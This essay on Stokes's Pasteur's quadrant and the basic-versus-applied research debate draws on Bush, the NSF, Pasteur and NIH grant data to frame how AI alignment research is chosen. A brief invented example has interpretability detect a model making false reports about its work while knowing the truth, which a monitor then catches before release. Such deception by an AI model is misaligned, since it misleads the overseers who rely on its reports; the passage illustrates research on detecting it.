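# Use-inspired basic research and Pasteur's quadrant as a framing for AI alignment

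## Basic research, applied research and the demand for an impact story

Use-inspired basic research seeks fundamental understanding of a question chosen partly for its practical use. Donald Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, used Louis Pasteur as his model case, because Pasteur laid the foundations of microbiology while working on practical problems such as spoiled wine and sick livestock. People working on AI safety have since used the idea in their own dispute about how researchers should choose what to study. Both the idea and the dispute make sense only in light of an older view that puts work aimed at understanding and work aimed at use at opposite ends of a single line.

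### The line from basic to applied

The best-known source of that picture is Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated American research during the Second World War. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how the country might carry the benefits of that effort into peacetime. His reply, *Science the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), proposed a new federal agency and gave a theory of why the government should pay for science.

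Bush wrote that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends." It yields general knowledge of nature and its laws, which helps answer many practical problems but may not completely answer any one of them. Applied research provides the complete answers. New products depend on new principles, which come from basic research. Bush called basic research scientific capital, a fund that practical work draws on, and he thought it was running low. On his estimates, industry and government raised their research spending from $140 million to $309 million between 1930 and 1940, nearly all of it for applied work, while spending by universities and research institutes rose from about $25 million to about $35.5 million. He argued that industry would not close the gap, because basic research is "essentially noncommercial in nature."

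Later readers condensed this into the linear model of innovation, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, then to production. People often credit the model to Bush, but Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, called its precise source nebulous because nobody had documented it. In a seminar on the same history, Godin credited W. Rupert Maclaurin, an MIT economist who in the 1940s and 1950s analysed innovation as a process with several stages.

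Stokes pointed out in *Completing the Bush Model* that Bush's two most famous sentences gave rise to two drawings. The sentence about practical ends led to a spectrum, with basic research at one end and applied research at the other. The claim that basic research is the "pacemaker of technological progress" led to the chain. Evidence against one drawing may not count against the other. For example, *RIP*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology against the whole distinction, notes that James Watt had his steam engine before physicists had the laws of thermodynamics. So the chain has the order wrong in at least some cases. Someone can accept this and still believe that thinking about engines distracts a physicist from thinking about heat, which is the idea behind the spectrum and the one that matters for AI alignment.

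Placing research on a single spectrum from pure understanding to pure use assumes that a project can gain one only by losing the other. If a project's position x runs from 0 (pure understanding) to 1 (pure use), its share of use is x and its share of understanding is 1 − x. Moving any project 0.1 towards use therefore lowers its share of understanding by 0.1. This trade-off comes from drawing one axis instead of two, not from observing how research is done. Official statistics have the same form. *Should We Abandon the Distinction Between Basic and Applied Research?* (Buck, 2022) reproduces a chart from the US National Institutes of Health in which the basic and applied shares add up to 100% every year.

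Bush himself ran into work that fits badly on a line from basic to applied research, where it can only go in the middle. He noted that much government research had practical long-run objectives but involved long investigations of a fundamental kind. He called it "intermediate in character", with less concern for immediate use than an industrial laboratory and less freedom than a university.

Stokes thought that readers had turned Bush's remark about practical ends into a definition he never intended, and that for Bush the true mark of basic research was its search for more general laws. But Bush also believed that basic and applied research compete. The historian Janet Abbate, in *Applied Science as a Political Construct*, quotes his warning that, under pressure for immediate results, "applied research invariably drives out pure." Unlike the arithmetic above, this claim concerns what happens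 to budgets and attention when a funder wants results soon. It could be true even of an institution whose projects all combined understanding with use.

Scientists had their own reasons to like the picture. On Stokes's account, they wanted the federal government to keep funding research after the war but to have less control over its content. Bush's organisational plan would have given them some of this by insulating the new agency from politics, but it failed. By the time Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, other agencies had taken over nuclear, military and medical research. Bush's theory was more successful than his plan. It held that basic research produces technology only when nobody steers it, which gave a government that wanted technology a reason to leave scientists alone.

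### Motive, freedom and predictability

The new foundation soon tried to define the research it was funding. *What Is Basic Research?* (1953), an essay in its third annual report, reprints several of Bush's paragraphs and then offers another test. On this test, what mainly separates basic from applied research is how much freedom the scientist has. Someone doing applied research starts from a problem that is already defined and tries to solve it as well as its conditions allow, while someone doing basic research is limited only by imagination and ability.

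This differs from Bush's test, though the two appear a page apart. The same pages describe the basic scientist as someone with "a driving curiosity about the unknown," and basic research as "a game of chance" where immediate utility is concerned. Motive concerns what the scientist wants, freedom concerns who picks the problem, and predictability concerns how well anyone can foresee how the results will be used.

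In ordinary cases, the same research can count as basic by one of these criteria and applied by another. A chemist might want to cure malaria, have a grant that lets her study whatever she likes, and have no idea which of her studies will help. Her research is applied by motive but basic by freedom and predictability. Her colleague might love molecules for their own sake but spend his days on a test procedure that his employer specified, with a result that everyone can roughly foresee. His research is basic by motive but applied by the other two criteria. Buck makes the general point that the usual criteria do not exclude one another, since a person can work on a practical problem out of curiosity, with great freedom, or with consequences that nobody can predict.

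Even the foundation's own grants show the difficulty. One went to Wolf Vishniac of Yale, who was trying to reproduce the essential features of photosynthesis in a chemical solution. The foundation added that one could now picture factories making food and fuel from sunlight. It also argued that agencies with practical goals should support basic research in areas close to their operations. In such research, the funder has a use in mind, but the scientist remains free and may think only about the puzzle. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who examined the definitions in 1967, observed that an investigator could regard a project as "quite fundamental" while its funder regarded it as "definitely applied."

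Abbate, who reports Brooks's remark, found five criteria in the foundation's debates: motive, autonomy, whether the scientist studies nature or the human-made world, whether the resulting knowledge is general or targeted, and whether other researchers or practical people will use it. She argues that combining these criteria can produce incoherent definitions. People would define basic science by the kind of knowledge it produced and applied science by its intended use, which left no place for theoretical work with practical implications. She concludes that "applied science" was a political term, which people redefined to suit the agenda of the day. Politics may not explain all of this, but it is still useful to ask which criterion someone has in mind before agreeing that a piece of work is "basic."

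Bush's argument for leaving scientists free relies on the claim that some fraction of basic research is statistically certain to prove highly useful, although nobody can accurately predict the results of any one investigation. The foundation compared this to drilling for oil, where the good wells more than pay for the dry ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that each project independently has a 2% chance of leading to an important use. A funder who backs only one project will very probably see no important use, but backing 200 gives a chance of 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, of at least one. So it can be sensible to fund many projects even if no one can predict what any one of them will be good for.

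The argument is sound as far as it goes, but Bush gave no figure for the fraction of basic research that proves useful. His evidence was a set of successes, such as wartime medicine, which drew on a backlog of earlier basic research, and radar, many of whose leading developers had been studying the atomic nucleus before the war. A funder cannot work out from successes picked out afterwards how much research led to nothing useful. The argument also includes no timescale, so it may be little comfort to a funder who needs results by a particular date.

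### Alignment research and the impact story

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. A typical question is whether a model that follows its instructions during a safety test still follows them when nothing suggests that anyone is checking.

A neural network's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and no programmer wrote the rules it follows. Interpretability, one part of the field, studies what happens inside a trained network, and its mechanistic branch looks for the causal mechanisms behind the behaviour. An interpretability researcher might ask whether a model's internal activity still contains information about the true answer when the model gives a false one.

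Agent theory, also called agent foundations, is less tied to existing machines. It is mathematical and conceptual work on what goals, beliefs and decisions are for any agent, whether a person, a program or something nobody has built yet. One question is under what assumptions an agent pursuing a goal would let people replace that goal.

All of this work is supposed to make AI less dangerous, and it is natural to ask how. An impact story is a stated causal path from a piece of research to lower risk from AI. Researchers also call it a theory of impact or a theory of change. For the question about false answers, an invented story might run like this:

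1. Researchers find a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model states something false while the true answer is present inside it, and that stays absent when the model is simply mistaken.
2. Engineers build a monitor that detects the pattern, and it works on new models as well as on the one the researchers studied.
3. Before releasing a new model, a company runs the monitor while the model reports on its own work, and the monitor picks out false reports that human reviewers had accepted.
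4. The people who decide on the release treat those detections as evidence, and they withhold the model from tasks where nobody can check its reports.
5. The restriction prevents harm that an unrestricted release would have caused.

Any link can fail. The pattern may exist in only one model, the monitor may raise so many false alarms that people ignore it, or the company may release the model anyway because a competitor is about to release one. If each link has a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.7^5, or about 17%. At 90% per link, it is 59%. A researcher who writes the links down can see which is weakest, and it may well have nothing to do with neural networks.

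But the 17% is the chance that the research helps by this one path, not the value of the research. The same discovery might help through some use that nobody has thought of, which a story written in advance can't include.

People in the field disagree about whether researchers should have to produce an impact story before they start work. Supporters argue that time and skilled people are scarce, that researchers can spend years on a fascinating question that has no bearing on any danger, and that someone who cannot sketch even a rough path to a safer outcome has little reason to expect one. Opponents argue that the demand steers researchers away from important discoveries and towards projects whose impact is easy to explain because their uses are already obvious.

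The objection predates AI. Buck quotes a passage on bacteriology from an essay in praise of useless knowledge by Abraham Flexner, the founder of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Flexner claimed that Pasteur and his fellow bacteriologists could never have brought about the field's benefits "if the idea of possible use had permeated their minds." Pasteur is a strange example, given that Stokes would later build his case for use-inspired research on him.

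Funders who want an impact story can demand several different things of a researcher. They can ask her to have a use in mind, which concerns her motive. They can refuse to fund work without a story, which limits her freedom. They can require the story in advance, which assumes that someone can predict how the research will lead to a use. A researcher who cares about little except the danger from AI easily meets the first demand, but she may not yet be able to say honestly how the problem she is working on bears on that danger.

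The conflict between curiosity and impact stories may be real, or it may come from picturing research as a single line from basic to applied. On that picture, any step towards use is a step away from understanding, so those who object to impact stories are right by definition. Stokes's two-dimensional scheme of 1997 treats understanding and use as separate questions, which makes it an empirical question whether funders lose discoveries by asking for impact stories.

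## Stokes's two-dimensional scheme of 1997

Stokes taught politics and public affairs at Princeton, and his book is as much about what governments should fund as about the history of science. He developed the scheme because Pasteur has no good place on the line from basic to applied research. Pasteur belongs at both the far basic end and the far applied end, but a single point can't be in two places. Stokes also considered the middle, since Pasteur cared about both goals, but a project there has only half of each. Wolfe (2016), in *Rethinking the basic-applied dichotomy*, adds that the middle is ambiguous, because work that contributes to neither goal could end up there too.

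Stokes folded the basic half of the line upwards through ninety degrees at its midpoint. The vertical axis now measures how far the quest for fundamental understanding motivates the research, and the horizontal axis measures how far considerations of use motivate it. Each project has two scores, u for use and v for understanding, and neither determines the other. The old line contains only the points where u + v = 1. If Pasteur scores close to 1 on both, his sum is close to 2, so he is not on that line.

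### Two questions and four cells

In the familiar version of the scheme, each axis is a yes-or-no question. One is whether a quest for fundamental understanding inspires the research, and the other is whether considerations of use inspire it. Stokes saw no reason why the answers had to be yes or no, but he presented them that way, remarking that the whole world loves dichotomies.

| | Considerations of use: no | Considerations of use: yes |
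|---|---|---|
| **Quest for understanding: yes** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| **Quest for understanding: no** | No name (research behind a guide to birds) | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

The lower left cell, which Stokes left unnamed and people often assume is empty, holds research that systematically explores a particular phenomenon without seeking a general explanation or an application. Klahr (2019) reprints Stokes's passage on the cell in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur’s Quadrant*. Stokes's example is the recording of each bird species' appearance and frequency that underlies Peterson's guide to North American birds. He thought bird watchers might like to call the cell Peterson's quadrant, but he considered the example too limited to justify the name. Sousa, Igami and Bido (2009), in *R&D Management and the Stokes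 Diagram*, interpret the cell as also including studies that prepare the way for pure basic research.

The example may look odd because a bird guide is useful. It fits only if the people who recorded the birds did not do so to produce a guide.

Stokes insisted that some research belongs in the cell for work low on both aims because this helps show that the two aims can vary separately. On the old line, less of one aim always meant more of the other, so no research could be low on both or high on both. The bird research is low on both, and Pasteur's work is high on both.

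Stokes also separates curiosity from basic research in this passage. He wrote that curiosity may drive research in the unnamed cell just as it does in Bohr's, except that it is about particular things instead of general ones. So a researcher who follows her curiosity isn't necessarily seeking fundamental understanding, since she may be cataloguing particulars, as a birdwatcher does.

In 1994 Stokes joked that naming the cell was "a growth industry", and people are still proposing names. *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, an abstract from a 2026 meeting of the American Physical Society, proposes "Fermi's quadrant", for work that starts from existing knowledge and puts it to a new use. Its example is the step from nuclear physics to the atom bomb. But the abstract sorts research by its starting point, whereas Stokes sorted it by its aim. People who build a bomb have a use in mind, so Stokes's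 questions would put them on the right-hand side of the table.

### Pasteur's path to the germ theory

As a young crystallographer at the École Normale, Pasteur took on the puzzle of racemic acid. Stokes treated this early work as purely a search for understanding, with no use in view. That places Pasteur at this stage in Bohr's quadrant rather than the one that bears his own name.

The change came with Pasteur's work on fermentation. Sousa and colleagues, drawing on Stokes's book, recount how a line of research that began with racemic acid led him to the micro-organisms that ferment beet juice into alcohol. The practical problem was how to get alcohol from the juice, but Pasteur pursued a general question in chemistry and biology, which was what fermentation is and what causes it. The answers to the questions about understanding and use are therefore both yes, because he wanted to find the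 cause of a natural process, not just a recipe, and the alcohol business gave him a reason to study beet juice in particular.

Pasteur then worked for French makers of wine, beer and vinegar, who wanted better processes. A review of Stokes on the blog The Roots of Progress calls this a mundane engineering task, but by asking why the processes behaved as they did, Pasteur discovered that some organisms live without oxygen. This fact bears on what any living thing requires, though the vinegar makers didn't need to know it for its own sake. According to the 2026 physics abstract, the work on wine also led him to disprove the theory that life could arise spontaneously.

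If microbes make wine and spoil it, they may also make animals ill. Education Week (2003) traces the path from fermentation to the germ theory of disease, and from there to pasteurisation, large-scale brewing, antiseptic routines in hospitals and vaccines. Pasteur was now asking, at the most fundamental level he could reach, what process causes disease in silkworms, anthrax in sheep and cattle, cholera in chickens and rabies in people. Most of these diseases were costing farmers money, and rabies was killing people. An investigator with no interest in use could have picked organisms that were easier to study.

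Sousa and colleagues observe that Pasteur's research became more fundamental while the problems he chose became more applied, which could not happen if basic and applied research were opposite ends of a single line.

The Roots of Progress interprets the same history differently. It argues that a project has one goal at any given moment, either discovery or invention, and that Pasteur was unusually quick to switch between them. His work on fermentation began with a practical goal that turned into a scientific one. His work on livestock disease began as science and turned practical when a botched experiment gave him the clue to a vaccine. Both readings may be right about what Pasteur was thinking at a given moment. Use-inspired basic research only requires that a use helped to select the question, and the investigator can then work on that question for weeks without thinking about the use.

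### Bohr, Edison and what the axes measure

Stokes placed Bohr in the upper left cell because Bohr had no immediate use in mind while he searched for a model of the atom. Stokes also noted that Bohr's ideas remade the world. Few pieces of research have had larger practical consequences, but this does not move Bohr to the right, because the horizontal axis measures whether a use guided the work while he was doing it.

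Edison's place in the scheme also depends on what he was looking for. He made an observation of fundamental importance, but he stays in the bottom row because he wasn't seeking fundamental understanding. According to Stokes, he never allowed the people at his Menlo Park laboratory five minutes to consider the deeper significance of what they found while developing commercial electric lighting. One night Edison heated a filament in a vacuum and saw something unexpected, which physicists now call the Edison effect. He wrote it down in his notebook and went straight on with the lamp. Stokes repeated the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's remark that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had thought about what the effect implied.

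The axes classify research by its aims at the time of the work. Beckmann (2015), in *Of Quadrants and Fish Scales*, likewise takes the scheme to rest on the motives that initiate research. People easily confuse these aims with results. Wolfe, for example, introduces the scheme by noting that Pasteur's work makes "both basic and applied contributions", which is also true of Bohr's. If the scheme classified research by results, Bohr would move to Pasteur's cell once someone found a use for his work on the atom. Nobody could classify a project until long after it ended, so the scheme would be useless to funders, who have to choose projects beforehand.

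Sorting research by its aims can also put identical experiments in different categories. Wolfe repeats Harvey Brooks's example of research on semiconducting materials, which was basic before the invention of the transistor but might count as applied afterwards, because a physicist measuring the same crystal was then likely to have a use in mind.

Aims are also easy to profess, but Stokes described the work in Pasteur's cell as directly influenced "in its course" by both goals. This suggests testing whether the researcher would still have chosen the same problems in the same order without the use in mind. The mature Pasteur plainly would not have, but a scientist who adds a sentence about curing cancer to the end of a grant application may well have. If so, the sentence does not change her project's place in the scheme.

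Stokes thought many researchers belonged in Pasteur's quadrant. John Maynard Keynes clearly did, because he wanted to understand how economies work at the most fundamental level in order to relieve the misery of the Depression. Industry and the needs of the British empire inspired much of Lord Kelvin's physics. The German and later American chemists who laid the basis of the dye industry also sought both understanding and practical use, as did the founders of modern demography. Sousa and colleagues add the work of Noyes and Lewis in chemical engineering.

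The basic research of the Manhattan Project also fits Pasteur's quadrant, at least by Stokes's questions. He described the atomic weapons as the product of "basic nuclear science research", and that research was done during the war in order to build them. Much of the rest of the project was engineering with a fixed target, which belongs in Edison's quadrant. A large programme can span several quadrants, so it often makes more sense to classify its parts.

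Stokes concluded from such cases that every basic scientific discipline owes its modern form partly to use-inspired basic research. This is a bold claim to rest on a list of examples. The examples show that research can pursue both understanding and use, and that some of the best science has come from doing so, but they cannot show how common such research is or how often it produces neither understanding nor anything useful.

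### Whose aims count

Irving Langmuir, one of Stokes's favourite examples, is a harder case than Keynes. While working for General Electric, he became fascinated by the surfaces of the company's electronic components. He worked out their physics, won a Nobel Prize for it, and laid the basis for patents that secured the company's market position for years. But fascination is a motive of the Bohr type, and the patents were a result of the work rather than a motive for it. The case looks use-inspired because General Electric, which paid for the work, had a use in mind.

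Stokes's two questions concern what inspires the research, but they don't specify whether the scientist's or the sponsor's motives count. These motives often agree, and when they don't, the same project can fall into two cells.

The physicist and historian Gerald Holton described such a case at the conference where Stokes gave his lecture (transcribed in Columbia University's *Science The Endless Frontier 1945-1995*, 1994). In 1978, while Frank Press, the US president's science adviser, was helping to plan the next year's research budget, the president asked his Cabinet members which research questions mattered to the nation. Their questions included what physical processes govern the climate and how the material that pervades the universe collects into complex organic molecules. Holton pointed out that a good academic department would accept any of these as a topic for the purest kind of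 doctoral thesis, although they came from people running government departments.

Suppose a chemist takes up the question about organic molecules because she likes the chemistry of interstellar dust. Her own aims place her in Bohr's quadrant, but the government's aims place her in Pasteur's. The malaria researcher with an unrestricted grant, from the earlier discussion of motive and freedom, is the opposite case, because the researcher has a use in mind and the funder may not care about it.

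The most sensible reading of the definition seems to be that work is use-inspired if a use played a part in choosing the question, whoever chose it. The Cabinet's question about climate then qualifies even when the physicist who answers it thinks only of physics. This reading also accommodates Langmuir, and under it a funder can pursue a use without interfering in the laboratory. *The False Dichotomy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends this approach, calling for more research driven by the needs of society and carried on with the imagination and flexibility that people associate with basic science.

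On this reading, a project's cell indicates very little about how free its scientists are. Pasteur and the physicists at Los Alamos share a cell, but the Manhattan Project's scientists, as Stokes told the same conference, detested the secrecy and arbitrary intervention they met under General Leslie Groves. Holton read out a New York Times editorial from the day after Hiroshima that took the opposite view. In it, the paper told professors who opposed the planning of research that a directed team had done in three years what might have taken lone scientists half a century. The Times and the scientists disagreed about who should control research, which is a separate question from whether research should have a use.

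When funding depends on the aims of research, researchers have a reason to misdescribe those aims. In 1993, as Holton reported, a US Senate committee told the National Science Foundation that at least 60% of its annual research activities should be "strategic in nature". It also warned against passing off curiosity-driven work as strategic. The committee evidently expected scientists to relabel their existing work, and Stokes's diagram, which sorts research by inspiration, does not prevent this.

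### Two tracks that meet

Fifteen pages after the famous table, Stokes's book has a second diagram, which he called a revised dynamic model. Klahr considers it the more important of the two and complains that hardly anyone cites it. The table classifies research at one moment, while the second diagram shows what leads to what.

Time runs from the bottom of the diagram to the top, with understanding rising on the left and technology on the right. Pure basic research can add to understanding with very little input from technology, and engineers can improve a device by tinkering, without any new science. But Stokes called the two tracks "loosely coupled" because either can at times strongly affect the other, often through use-inspired basic research. Bush's linear model has one route, from understanding to technology. Stokes's model keeps that route and adds three more: from understanding to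 more understanding, from technology to better technology, and from technology to new understanding.

Klahr gives his own example of each crossing. Solid-state physics led to the mobile phone, the direction Bush would have expected. In the other direction, the problems of running Edison's power networks led to abstract mathematical theories of network complexity.

Stokes focused mostly on the route from technology to understanding because he thought people underrated it. The familiar part of this route is the instruments and techniques that scientists have relied on since Galileo's time, which Brooks (1994), in *The Relationship Between Science and Technology*, lists among technology's contributions to science. Stokes also meant that science increasingly explains phenomena that exist only because somebody built them. No scientist had seen surfaces like Langmuir's until General Electric made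 them. Wolfe gives two more modest examples from psychology. Researchers might never have measured how light exposure shifts the body's daily clock if air travel had not produced jet lag. Wolfe began studying how people search for very rare targets after noticing that airport baggage screeners look all day for something that is almost never there.

A trained neural network is another man-made object that raises its own scientific questions. If Stokes is right, there is no reason to expect interpretability research to be shallow just because the researchers are studying a commercial product.

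In Stokes's second diagram, the dynamic model, progress may pass through Pasteur's cell or bypass it, and research inside the cell may lead back out to pure science or to pure application. Stokes drew no arrows on his table, but Klahr found that papers citing him often add them, pointing up and to the right, as though all research ought to end up in Pasteur's cell. One paper on education refers to Stokes's "most productive" quadrant, and another argues that professional schools should probably not employ faculty who work in the other cells.

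Klahr goes a little too far, though, when he says that Stokes did not want government funding to favour Pasteur's cell. Stokes ended his lecture by calling for a new account of science that would "very much accent the importance" of the work in that cell. He did not rank any kind of research above the others as research, but he thought a government short of money would find use-inspired work the easiest to justify.

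### Scientific promise and social need

The last two of Stokes's five chapters cover the relationship between science and government. He believed the post-war bargain was bound to fail. Scientists had told the public that heavy investment in pure science would yield the technology to meet all of society's needs. Decades later, the public could see needs that were still unmet, including some that technology had created, and it was entitled to end the bargain.

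Stokes proposed instead to choose research by two judgements made together. The first is whether the research has scientific promise, which depends on whether the question is ripe and the work is likely to teach something. He wanted this judgement to be absolutely rigorous. The second is whether the research meets a social need. He argued that in a democracy this judgement has to come from people with legitimate authority, such as the president and Congress, and that scientists can't make it on the public's behalf. According to a review of the book in Pesquisa FAPESP, the magazine of a Brazilian research funder, agencies would in practice build research agendas around national needs, such as the environment.

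Promise and need resemble the two axes but differ from them. The axes record what people aim at, whereas promise is a forecast about the work and need is a fact about the world. A researcher may sincerely aim at a use that nobody needs. Need also concerns a problem, such as disease or the climate, rather than a particular study, so a funder can be sure that the problem matters without knowing how the study will help solve it. Under Stokes's proposal, an alignment researcher would therefore have to show that her question lies in an area where ignorance is dangerous and that she has a good chance of learning something. She would not need an impact story that traces the links from her result to a safer outcome.

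Stokes did not say how to combine the judgements of promise and need, and the method can change which project ranks first. For example, invented project A scores 9 out of 10 for promise and 2 for need, B scores 6 and 6, and C scores 3 and 10. Adding the scores gives 11, 12 and 13, which ranks C first. Multiplying them gives 18, 36 and 30, which ranks B first. Multiplication also gives zero to any project with no identified need, however promising, so Bohr's work on the atom would have gone unfunded. Stokes plainly did not want that, so he can't have meant need to be a requirement for every project. He said that combining the judgements would require new institutions, which would take another whole lecture to discuss.

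At the same conference the historian I. Bernard Cohen recalled why scientists of the 1940s distrusted choosing research by need. The physicist Karl Compton used to ask what would have happened if someone in the nineteenth century had set out to improve lighthouses. The money would have gone to fuels, wicks, mirrors and lenses, rather than to the experiments on twitching frogs' legs and on wires moving past magnets that led to electric current. Cohen added the example of hybrid maize, from a book he had written on the practical benefits of pure science. The research involved inbreeding plants for several generations, which makes them scrawny and nearly barren, so it looked like a poor way to improve a crop. The scientists who did it were interested in the evolutionary history of maize, and a different group later turned their results into a product.

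These stories are good evidence that a funder who looked only at need would miss important things. They are weaker evidence against Stokes, who wanted to keep pure research and thought his proposal would bring it more money. He argued that if the public supports a field because it solves problems, it will also end up supporting the pure science related to it. He cited condensed-matter physics, polymer chemistry and molecular biology, where the invention of recombinant DNA techniques led to rapid growth in pure research. But the useful work succeeded in all three fields, and if a field disappointed the public, the related pure science might lose support too.

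His proposal also leaves open how large the budget should be. When an audience member asked what measures could guide the scale of public investment in research, Stokes replied that there were none and never would be.

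## How the scheme has been criticised and tested

Stokes died before his book appeared, so he never answered the critics who thought he had changed too little. George E. Brown, a US congressman, wrote on the back cover that he hoped the book would "finally lay to rest" the separation between basic and applied research. Sixteen years later, Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel (2013) remarked in *The Discovery-Invention Cycle* that presidents still used both terms in their State of the Union addresses.

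### Discovery, invention and the transistor

Narayanamurti and his co-authors thought Stokes was partly to blame for keeping the terms "basic" and "applied" in use. He gave each its own axis, but even his favourite cell is called use-inspired basic research. They also objected to classifying research by researchers' motives at the outset. Much of the value of research depends on how other people take it up, which may take decades, so they wanted funders to look at a much longer period.

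They proposed the terms discovery and invention instead. Discovery means creating new knowledge and facts about the world. Invention means building up knowledge until it yields a new tool, device or process that serves a particular purpose. Either can lead to the other, or to more of its own kind, and they called this process the discovery-invention cycle.

Their main example is the transistor. William Shockley, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain were studying semiconductors at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, when they found that a small signal at one contact on a crystal could control a larger current through it. They won the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering this transistor effect. They could not demonstrate the effect without a transistor, so they had to invent the device to make the discovery. The discovery set off a wave of research into semiconductor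 physics, and the invention led to a class of devices that replaced vacuum tubes.

Narayanamurti and colleagues followed the consequences through five more Nobel Prizes. Twice, an invention made a new discovery in physics possible. A later kind of transistor confines its current to a very thin layer. Klaus von Klitzing used such layers to study the voltage that a magnetic field produces across a current, and found that it changed in steps instead of smoothly. The steps were so exact that they are now used to define electrical resistance. Zhores Alferov and Herbert Kroemer stacked different semiconductors in layers to make faster transistors and better lasers. Horst Störmer and Daniel Tsui then used layered crystals to discover something that behaved like a particle with a third of an electron's charge.

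This is a good argument against the chain from basic research to technology, but a weaker one against Stokes, whose second diagram already has a route from technology to new understanding. According to the version in Issues in Science and Technology, Stokes let science and technology mix only in use-inspired basic research. That isn't quite fair, since he thought only that they often met there. The same version also attributes to him the belief that research was "best carried out" in Pasteur's quadrant, which is the misreading that Klahr found among writers on education. The transistor is also consistent with Stokes's scheme, since research on the physics of crystals funded by a telephone company fits easily in Pasteur's quadrant.

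Sorting research by its results still gives four cells, because research can produce a discovery, an invention, both or neither. These cells are less informative than Stokes's. The people who recorded North American birds established new facts about the world, as Bohr did, so both made discoveries. Edison also made one when he noticed something odd in his lamp. Stokes could separate these three because he asked who was looking for a general explanation.

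Narayanamurti and his co-authors accept that motives matter but want to consider results as well. This seems right for judging research afterwards, if not for choosing it. But their evidence is six prizes that they chose because the prizes were connected. These show that discovery and invention can contribute to each other for fifty years, but they leave out all the semiconductor research that led nowhere.

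In his Nobel lecture, Shockley complained that people too often used words like "pure" and "fundamental" to rank research done for aesthetic satisfaction above research done to improve a process. His complaint was about status, which a new diagram may not do much to change.

### What the old distinction is still good for

One reason to keep the words "basic" and "applied" is that they help decide who should pay for research. A company that learns something general can't stop its competitors from using it, so it will tend to spend too little on such knowledge, and the government can make up the difference. Even the essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* that declares the distinction dead grants that it gave a clear test of where government funding should stop.

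The test works only roughly, because what matters is whether a company can profit from the research, and basic research is only the most common case where it can't. Hart and Kearney (2017), in *ARPA-E*, report that oil and gas companies and electric utilities spend about 0.25% of their revenue on research and development. They argue that energy companies neglect plenty of applied work too, partly because the market doesn't reward anyone for reducing pollution. A government that funded only basic research would leave that applied work neglected.

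Another reason is that a separate category protects basic research from people who want results soon. Bush feared this pressure, and the history of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gives his fear some support. The Defense Department founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the agency has funded work ranging from broadly defined basic research to weapons with short deadlines. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how its focus shifted back and forth. During the Vietnam War it turned from long-term research towards military applications, and Congress required all military funding to have "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function." In the 1990s it returned to earlier-stage research. After 2001 a new director, Tony Tether, set out to bridge the gap between fundamental discovery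 and military use, and the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half while its total budget stayed the same.

Academic research is not the same as basic research, so the fall may overstate what happened. But it shows how an agency that pursues understanding and use under one mission can drift towards use without anybody deciding to cut basic research. A separate budget line for basic research would at least make the cut visible. Even someone who believes that Pasteur combined both aims perfectly could want separate funding for pure basic research, the kind Bohr did.

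The distinction also keeps two standards of success apart. A general explanation fails if it is false, even if it inspired a product that sells, and a device fails if it doesn't work, even if its makers learned a lot. A researcher who aims at both understanding and use can succeed in either way, but she can also excuse a weak theory because it is useful, or a useless result because it is deep. This is a good reason to ask about understanding and use separately. Stokes did ask about them separately, so the argument counts more against people who would abolish the distinction than against him.

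In *Nurturing transformative U.S. energy research*, Narayanamurti recommends insulating research from development, because the two need different organisational cultures, but not insulating science from technology. On this view, the physicist and the engineer at Bell Labs belong together, and both need protection from the people who have to ship a product. He therefore agrees with defenders of the old distinction that exploratory work needs protection, but disagrees with them about which work counts as exploratory.

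### What became of 365,380 medical grants

If the old line were a good guide, applied research should lead to uses more often than basic research, or at least sooner. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) tested this in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* by linking grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to patents. Their sample of 365,380 grants includes almost all those the agency awarded between 1980 and 2007.

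They looked for two kinds of link. A direct link exists when a patent acknowledges the grant, usually because the funded scientists or their university patented their own result. An indirect link exists when a published article acknowledges the grant and a private company's patent later cites that article. Patent applicants have to list earlier work that bears on whether their invention is new, and they, rather than patent examiners, supply over 90% of patents' citations to scientific articles.

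Of the grants, 30,829 (8.4%) led to a patent directly and 112,408 (31%) did so indirectly, through published research that a patent cited. Most of the visible practical effect therefore came through companies that read the research. Links to patents on approved drugs were much rarer, at under 1% of grants directly and about 5% indirectly. Bush had promised that some basic research would prove highly useful but did not say how much. These are among the first figures for a whole funding agency, though being cited in a patent is a much lower standard than being highly useful.

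To compare basic with applied grants, Li and colleagues had to decide which were which. Since people disagree about the definition, they used four measures:

- A grant counted as disease-oriented if software matched its abstract to at least one disease in a standard medical vocabulary. Half of the grants did.
- It counted as patient-oriented if the software matched the abstract to the term for humans, as it did for 49%.
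- It counted as solicited if the agency had published a request for applications on a topic, which was true of 24%. For the rest, the scientist had proposed the topic.
- Among grants that were not disease-oriented, they recorded the most complex organism in the abstract, from viruses up to humans, on the theory that people study simple organisms to learn about life in general.

Whether a grant targeted a disease, was patient-oriented or funded work on complex organisms made little difference to how often companies' patents cited its research. In a comparison of grants of the same age, patents cited research from 35% of disease-oriented grants and 30% of the others. The rates for patient-oriented grants and the rest were virtually identical, and research on simple organisms was cited almost as often as research on complex ones. Grants that did not target a disease may have taken longer to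 contribute to approved drugs, but their contribution also kept growing for longer.

Such comparisons can mislead, because grants also differ in size and in who holds them. Li and her co-authors therefore estimated how likely a grant with no patent link so far was to get its first one in a given year. They controlled for the grant's budget, type, year and funding institute, and for the sex, degree and career length of the scientist in charge. The analysis with these controls covers about 224,000 grants.

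With these controls, disease-oriented grants had about 15% higher odds of a first link each year. Patient orientation made no difference, and solicited grants had about 16% lower odds. The appendix describes the effect for solicited grants as statistically insignificant, but that seems to be a mistake, since the estimate is 0.839 with a standard error of 0.014, more than ten standard errors from no effect. The effect is insignificant only for patents on approved drugs.

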